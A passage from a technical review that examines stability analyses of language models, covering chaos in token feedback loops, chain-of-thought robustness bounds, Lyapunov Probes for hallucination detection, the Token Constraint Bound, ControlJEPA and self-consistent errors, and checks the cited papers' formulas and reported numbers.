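One of the study's experiments supports the constant-disturbance explanation. Jaca and colleagues limited attention to a window of recent tokens. With intermediate windows, the runs never diverged, because the perturbed prompt dropped out of the window before any token had changed. The difference between the runs then disappeared, as it must when each layer attends only to a limited window and all the tokens in it are identical across runs. A chaotic system would have kept amplifying the difference. With much larger windows, the prompt stayed in the window and the runs diverged.

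Rounding may also have contributed. Most activations lay between 0.5 and 1, where neighbouring 16-bit numbers are about 0.0005 apart, and the pushes had lengths between 0.00025 and 0.0005.

### Feeding back an average instead of a token

The exponent becomes well defined if the model never has to choose. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, fed each model the average of all token embeddings, weighted by their next-token probabilities. He kept the prompt fixed and replaced the single fed-back vector at every step, so the state didn't grow. This gives a smooth map with the derivative

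DF = (1/T) · Σ_p · J

for models that use the same embeddings for input and output. T is the sampling temperature, Σ_p the covariance of the token embeddings under the next-token probabilities, and J the Jacobian of the network.

With two candidate tokens, Σ_p is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first. If the first token's score is higher by 1, p(1 − p)/T is 0.20 at T = 1 and only 0.0005 at T = 0.1. If the scores are tied, the same change in T raises it from 0.25 to 2.5. As T approaches zero, the derivative vanishes almost everywhere and becomes infinite at ties, which is why greedy decoding has no Lyapunov exponent.

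Jones found both repeating loops and chaos with positive exponents at moderate temperatures, in models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. For the smallest model, 30% of the settings in one range of temperatures and steering strengths met his test for chaos. When he changed only how the computer grouped requests into batches, which alters the rounding, the text changed in 173 of 192 chaotic loops but in only 7 of 192 periodic ones.

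Jones also proved that, at one setting, a cycle of eight states exists and attracts nearby states. He used interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges of numbers so that rounding errors can't invalidate the result. This proves local stability for a complete trained transformer in the feedback loop, but not for ordinary generation, where the context grows.

Ordinary generation can also fall into a loop, repeating the same phrase, and one can describe the loop's stability without derivatives. Farid studied such loops in GPT-2 and Pythia. At low temperature, the chance of leaving the loop at a given token is about m · e^(−Δ/T), where Δ is the gap between the score of the loop's token and the next-highest score, and m is the number of tokens tied at that next-highest score. With m = 1 and Δ = 4, the chance is 1.8% at T = 1 and 0.03% at T = 0.5. The gap grows as the phrase repeats and then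 levels off, so the chance of leaving falls but stays above zero.

### A bound over reasoning steps

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, treat each step of written reasoning, instead of each token, as one application of a map. The state after step k is h_k = f(h_(k−1), x), where x represents the question. If f stretches differences in h by at most γ and differences in x by at most C, then changing the question by δ changes the state after K steps by at most

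(Aγ^K + C(1 − γ^K)/(1 − γ)) · ‖δ‖

where A is the largest relative change after the first step. This is the geometric series from before, with the changed question acting as a disturbance at every step. Wang and colleagues assume that γ is below 1, so contraction is a premise of the analysis and not a result. As K grows, the bound approaches C‖δ‖/(1 − γ), which isn't zero. Even unlimited reasoning can't guarantee that the effect of a changed question disappears.

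They also conclude that more reasoning steps make the bound smaller, but under their definitions it gets larger. The first step starts from h = 0 for both questions, so A is at most C, which is less than C/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.5 and A = C = 1, the factor in front of ‖δ‖ is 1.5 for one step, 1.75 for two and nearly 2 for eight. Discrete tokens also conflict with the assumption that γ is finite, since near a tie between tokens an arbitrarily small change can produce a different sentence.

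In their experiments, longer reasoning was associated with more consistent answers. They gave four models the same questions with different prompts and measured the entropy of the answers, which is zero when all the answers agree. On MATH, a set of competition problems, normalised entropy was 0.475 for Llama 2 7B, which answered 14% correctly, and 0.097 for Qwen3 8B, which answered 77% correctly. Correct answers to the same question agree, so a more accurate model will usually score as more robust on this measure, whether or not its hidden states converge.

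## Lyapunov conditions in probes and prediction scores

Lyapunov Probes and the Token Constraint Bound each compute a stability score meant to show which of a model's answers to trust, although a model can also give a wrong answer very stably. ControlJEPA instead adds a stability penalty to the language model's training. Lyapunov Probes and ControlJEPA take their conditions from control theory, but none of the three methods proves that a language model's layers are stable.

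### Lyapunov Probes

Luan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Lyapunov Probes for Hallucination Detection in Large Foundation Models*, hypothesize that factual knowledge sits at stable points in a model's activation space. They divide this space into three regions. In the first, the model has the answer and small perturbations don't change it. In the second, the model lacks the answer and reliably declines to give one. The third is an unstable boundary between the other two, where they expect most hallucinations (fluent but false statements) to occur.

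Their formal stability criterion requires that perturbations below one threshold change the output by less than another. This limits sensitivity but doesn't require the state to rest at a point or return to it. Every continuous network meets the criterion if the first threshold is small enough, so the criterion means little until both thresholds are specified.

The probe reads the activations h of an early, a middle and a late layer, together with a number δ for the size of a perturbation:

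δ = 1 − cos(h, h′)

where h′ is the perturbed activation. Rotating an activation by 40° gives δ = 0.23, and rotating it by 90° gives δ = 1. Some of the perturbations change the text, by swapping words, inserting random tokens or rearranging a sentence. Others add Gaussian noise to the activations. The probe's output V(h, δ) lies between 0 and 1 and estimates how likely the model is to answer correctly.

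Training has two stages. In the first, the probe learns from unperturbed activations with the usual loss for a yes-or-no classifier,

−[y · ln V(h, 0) + (1 − y) · ln(1 − V(h, 0))]

where y is 1 if the model can answer the question and 0 if it can't. In the second stage, Luan and colleagues gradually add a penalty with weight λ:

λ · mean of max(0, ∂V/∂δ)

This is positive only where the probe's confidence rises with the size of the perturbation.

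The tests covered four language models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and four sets of questions. Performance was measured by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 100 for perfect predictions and equals the percentage of positive examples for random guessing. The average gain over an ordinary probe was 5.5 points on TriviaQA (trivia questions), 2.0 on PopQA (facts about well-known and obscure subjects), 1.5 on CoQA (questions within a conversation) and 0.3 on MMLU. The overall average gain is 2.3 points, or 3.4% in relative terms, but the paper's text gives 6.2%, which matches neither figure. On two models that also process images, the average gain was about 2 points.

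The ordinary probe also has a simpler design, so this comparison doesn't isolate the stability penalty. An ablation on TriviaQA does:

| Version | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-3-4B | Falcon-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Lyapunov Probe | 83.09 | 86.46 | 79.47 | 65.52 |
| Without the penalty | 78.13 | 82.86 | 74.19 | 62.48 |
| Without perturbation data | 82.41 | 82.35 | 79.92 | 65.65 |
| With a single layer | 77.34 | 82.16 | 77.59 | 60.50 |
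| Ordinary probe | 75.99 | 78.82 | 74.47 | 63.27 |

Removing the penalty lowers performance by 3.0 to 5.3 points, which is most of the average gain on this dataset. Removing the perturbation data makes a clear difference only for Llama-3-8B, although the drop is 2 to 4 points according to the text. The lack of a clear effect on the other models is odd if the probe works by learning how the language model responds to disturbances. Because δ is one of the probe's inputs, one can compute ∂V/∂δ without perturbed activations. The penalty may therefore help as a regulariser, a constraint that reduces overfitting. One could test this by giving the probe an extra, meaningless input and penalising the derivative of V with respect to that input in the same way.

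Luan and colleagues also ran the ablation only on the dataset with the largest gains, and they don't report the spread over random seeds. Probes trained on TriviaQA scored 5 to 21 points lower on CoQA and PopQA than probes trained on those datasets. (The paper's text gives 5 to 16.) Luan and colleagues don't report how well an ordinary probe transfers, so it isn't clear whether the penalty helps with new kinds of questions.

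### A Lyapunov function needs a next step

The probe's confidence must fall as the perturbation gets larger, whereas a Lyapunov function must fall from one step to the next along a trajectory. The difference in sign is easy to fix. The quantity

W(δ) = V(h, 0) − V(h, δ)

is zero without a perturbation and grows with its size, provided that V strictly decreases. It can then serve as a measure of deviation, which is the first half of what a Lyapunov function requires. The second half compares W before and after a layer, and nothing in the probe's loss does this.

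Suppose one system halves every perturbation e at each step and another doubles it. A probe with confidence exp(−|e|) meets the penalty's condition in both systems, because its confidence falls as |e| grows. But 1 − exp(−|e|) falls along the first system's trajectories and rises along the second's, so a probe can satisfy the condition even around an unstable point.

The probe can also satisfy the condition without any information about how the language model responds to perturbations. If it computes a score s(h) and outputs the sigmoid of s(h) − 5δ, its confidence falls with δ for every prompt and every language model. A probe that ignores δ has a derivative of zero and also incurs no penalty. Luan and colleagues present as evidence of stability that average confidence falls smoothly as δ goes from 0 to 1, from 0.80 to 0.50 for Qwen-3-4B and from 0.69 to 0.48 for Llama-3-8B. This confirms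 that the training worked, but it describes the probe's behavior, not that of the language model's layers.

The only remaining guarantee is that, if ∂V/∂δ is never positive, a larger δ can't raise the probe's confidence while h stays fixed. Even this holds only approximately, because training penalises violations at sampled points and doesn't rule them out elsewhere. It doesn't imply a decay rate, a protected radius or a bound on later layers.

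### The Token Constraint Bound

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence*, use a formula instead of a trained probe. They want to know how far the final hidden state h can move before the model's next-token prediction changes significantly. Let u_i be the output vector of token i, so that its score is z_i = u_i · h, and let p_i be its probability. The average output vector is ū = Σ p_i u_i. Their score is

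δ_TCB = ε / √(Σ p_i² ‖u_i − ū‖²)

The square root is the Frobenius norm of the Jacobian that maps a small change in h to the change in the probabilities. To first order, a change in h shorter than δ_TCB therefore changes the vector of probabilities by at most ε. Liu and colleagues set ε to 1 in all their experiments.

This isn't the distance at which the predicted token changes. That distance has an exact formula, because the scores are linear in h. If token 1 is in the lead, the shortest push that brings another token level with it has length

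min over j of (z_1 − z_j) / ‖u_1 − u_j‖

With only two tokens whose output vectors are a distance D apart, this is ln(p_1/p_2)/D, while the Token Constraint Bound is 1/(√2 · p_1 · p_2 · D). The table compares them for D = 1.

| Probability of the leading token | Shortest push to a tie | δ_TCB |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 2.2 | 7.9 |
| 0.99 | 4.6 | 71 |
| 0.999 | 6.9 | 708 |

At a tie, the smallest push can change the token, but δ_TCB is still 2.8. At a probability of 0.99, a push of 4.6 reaches a tie, yet δ_TCB is 71. The formula uses the sensitivity at the starting point. When the model is confident, the sensitivity there is tiny, but it increases as the push moves the state towards the tie. A smaller ε would scale down all the values but wouldn't bring the value at a tie to zero.

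δ_TCB can also rise as a prediction becomes less certain. If n tokens are equally likely and their output vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, δ_TCB is n/√(n − 1). That is 2 for two tokens and about 10 for 100, although an arbitrarily small change can decide which token ranks first in both cases. In Llama 3.1 8B, Liu and colleagues found that δ_TCB had a correlation of 0.95 with the effective number of candidate tokens across 309 varied prompts, and −0.40 with the gap between the top two tokens' scores. δ_TCB rose with this gap only on 360 prompts chosen for confident predictions, where the correlation was 0.62. Comparing δ_TCB across prompts is therefore risky unless the predictions are similarly confident.

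The formula also leaves out the layers before the final hidden state. The layers in between multiply a small perturbation at layer ℓ by J_(L−1) ⋯ J_ℓ before it reaches h_L. If those layers enlarge it fivefold, a margin of 2.2 at h_L corresponds to 0.44 at layer ℓ. If ℓ lies before an activation plateau, the model may tolerate a much larger perturbation there than at h_L. Liu and colleagues leave intermediate layers to future work.

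### ControlJEPA's tube

In *ControlJEPA* (2026), Nguyen, Vo and colleagues change the language model during fine-tuning so that its hidden states follow straighter paths. (This is a different Nguyen from the lead author of the PID steering study.) The steps here are token positions, not layers. For a segment of text, they take the final-layer states at its first and last tokens and draw the line v = h_end − h_start. Let a_t be the part of h_t − h_start that is perpendicular to v. The deviation at token t is

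V_t = ‖a_t‖² / ‖v‖²

and the condition they want is the familiar V_(t+1) ≤ γV_t + τ, with γ between 0 and 1. Because V is zero at the first token, the geometric series gives V_t ≤ τ/(1 − γ). All states then lie within a tube around the line, of radius

r* = √(τ/(1 − γ)) · ‖v‖

For γ = 0.95 and τ = 0.01, the radius is 45% of the line's length. The training loss adds a penalty to ordinary next-token prediction:

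L_total = L_next-token + λ · mean of σ(V_(t+1) − γV_t − τ)

Here σ is either ReLU, which is zero when the condition holds, or its smooth version, softplus, σ(x) = ln(1 + e^x).

If the tube had zero width, with every V_t equal to zero, all the hidden states of a segment would lie on one line and the model could express only a very limited set of next-token distributions. Nguyen and colleagues therefore use a weak penalty and let training violate the condition at some steps. In one test, accuracy was 86.78% with γ = 0.95 but 28.7% with the stricter γ = 0.8. Without the division by ‖v‖², the model can lower the penalty by shrinking all its hidden states. Accuracy fell to 6.3% when the division was removed.

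Once violations are allowed, the radius r* no longer applies, and what remains is a bound on the average:

mean V ≤ (τ + L_Lyap)/(1 − γ)

where L_Lyap is the mean penalty before multiplication by λ. In training it settled near 0.69, which the paper describes as softplus's minimum. But softplus has no positive minimum. It approaches zero for very negative inputs, and 0.69 is its value at an input of zero. With L_Lyap = 0.69 and γ = 0.95, the bound on mean V is about 14, so the average deviation could be up to 3.7 times the length of the line. The actual paths may be much straighter, but the theorem doesn't show it.

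A loss near 0.69 also suggests that most inputs to softplus are close to zero, where it is almost the straight line 0.69 + x/2. Averaged over a long segment, V_(t+1) − γV_t is roughly (1 − γ) times the mean of V. So if most inputs are close to zero, the penalty mostly reduces the average deviation, and whether V contracts from each token to the next matters little. Comparing ControlJEPA with a plain penalty on mean V would show whether the Lyapunov condition contributes anything.

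Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters from six families, using five random seeds. With the penalty, accuracy on GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and NQ-Open (factual questions) was about 10 percentage points higher than with standard fine-tuning. Compared with Semantic Tube Prediction, an earlier method that penalises changes of direction but not distance from the line, accuracy was about 6 points higher on GSM8K and 4 points higher on NQ-Open. On new text from one benchmark, the hidden states also stayed closer to the line during generation, when the penalty was no longer applied.

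These results don't show that the model resists perturbations, because V compares one run with a line between its own endpoints, while the perturbation equation compares two runs. Two runs that differ in one word could each follow a straight path and still end far apart. V also returns to zero at the last token by construction. ControlJEPA limits its guarantees to trajectories seen in training and to the geometry of hidden states, and excludes truthfulness.

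### Stable answers that are wrong

Luan and colleagues' three regions do not include false answers that remain stable under perturbation. But a model could learn a common misconception as firmly as a fact, and the definition of stability would not distinguish the two.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such errors in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They call an error self-consistent if 15 random samples all have the same meaning as the model's most likely answer. They tested how well different methods separate errors from correct answers, using AUROC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The table gives the range of scores across four models and two datasets.

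| Method | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy (variation in meaning across samples) | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The first column supports a link between instability and error, since answers that vary from sample to sample are often wrong. The second column shows the limit of this link, because it covers errors that Tan and colleagues selected for their lack of variation. That selection makes some drop in semantic entropy inevitable. The probes also do worse on these errors but remain well above chance, so hidden states contain information about correctness that repeated sampling misses. A Lyapunov Probe may use this information too, since it is trained on labels of which answers are correct. Its accuracy is therefore not evidence that correct answers are more stable.

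A large gap between the top two scores makes an answer robust to both repeated sampling and perturbed activations, but the two are different tests. The Token Constraint Bound gives more direct evidence about perturbations, at least for the final hidden state. On one GSM8K problem about a man who trims trees, Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly with a bound of 8.2. After Liu and colleagues added the irrelevant remark that he works seven days a week, accuracy fell to zero and the bound rose to 47. With different instructions and no worked examples, the answer was still wrong and the bound reached 49,450.

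The last figure exaggerates the stability of the wrong answer. The gap between the top two scores rose only from 3.25 to 11.29, so if the output vectors are similarly far apart, the distance to a tie grew about 3.5-fold, not 6,000-fold. Liu and colleagues also typically measure stability just before the first token of the final answer, when the model has already written out its reasoning, so high stability may only mean that the model is about to copy its own result.

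The mean δ_TCB was also higher for MMLU questions that the model often got wrong. It was 772 for questions answered with 90% accuracy and 1,983 for ambiguous ones answered with 40% accuracy. A few very large values can dominate such means, and the paper calls these results illustrative. However, when the researchers varied the wording of prompts, those chosen for both accuracy and a high δ_TCB had a worst-case accuracy of 65%, compared with 40% for those chosen by perplexity. Stability may therefore help make correct answers reliable even if it can't identify which answers are correct.

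The problem may be worse in larger models. Across Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors became much rarer with size, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. If a small and a large model both make 12 self-consistent errors, but the small one makes 18 inconsistent errors and the large one makes 4, the share of errors that a consistency check would miss rises from 40% to 75%.

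A second model can catch some of these errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore passed each answer through another model and combined a probe on that model's hidden states with the original probe. This raised the range for self-consistent errors from 0.75–0.86 to 0.81–0.93.
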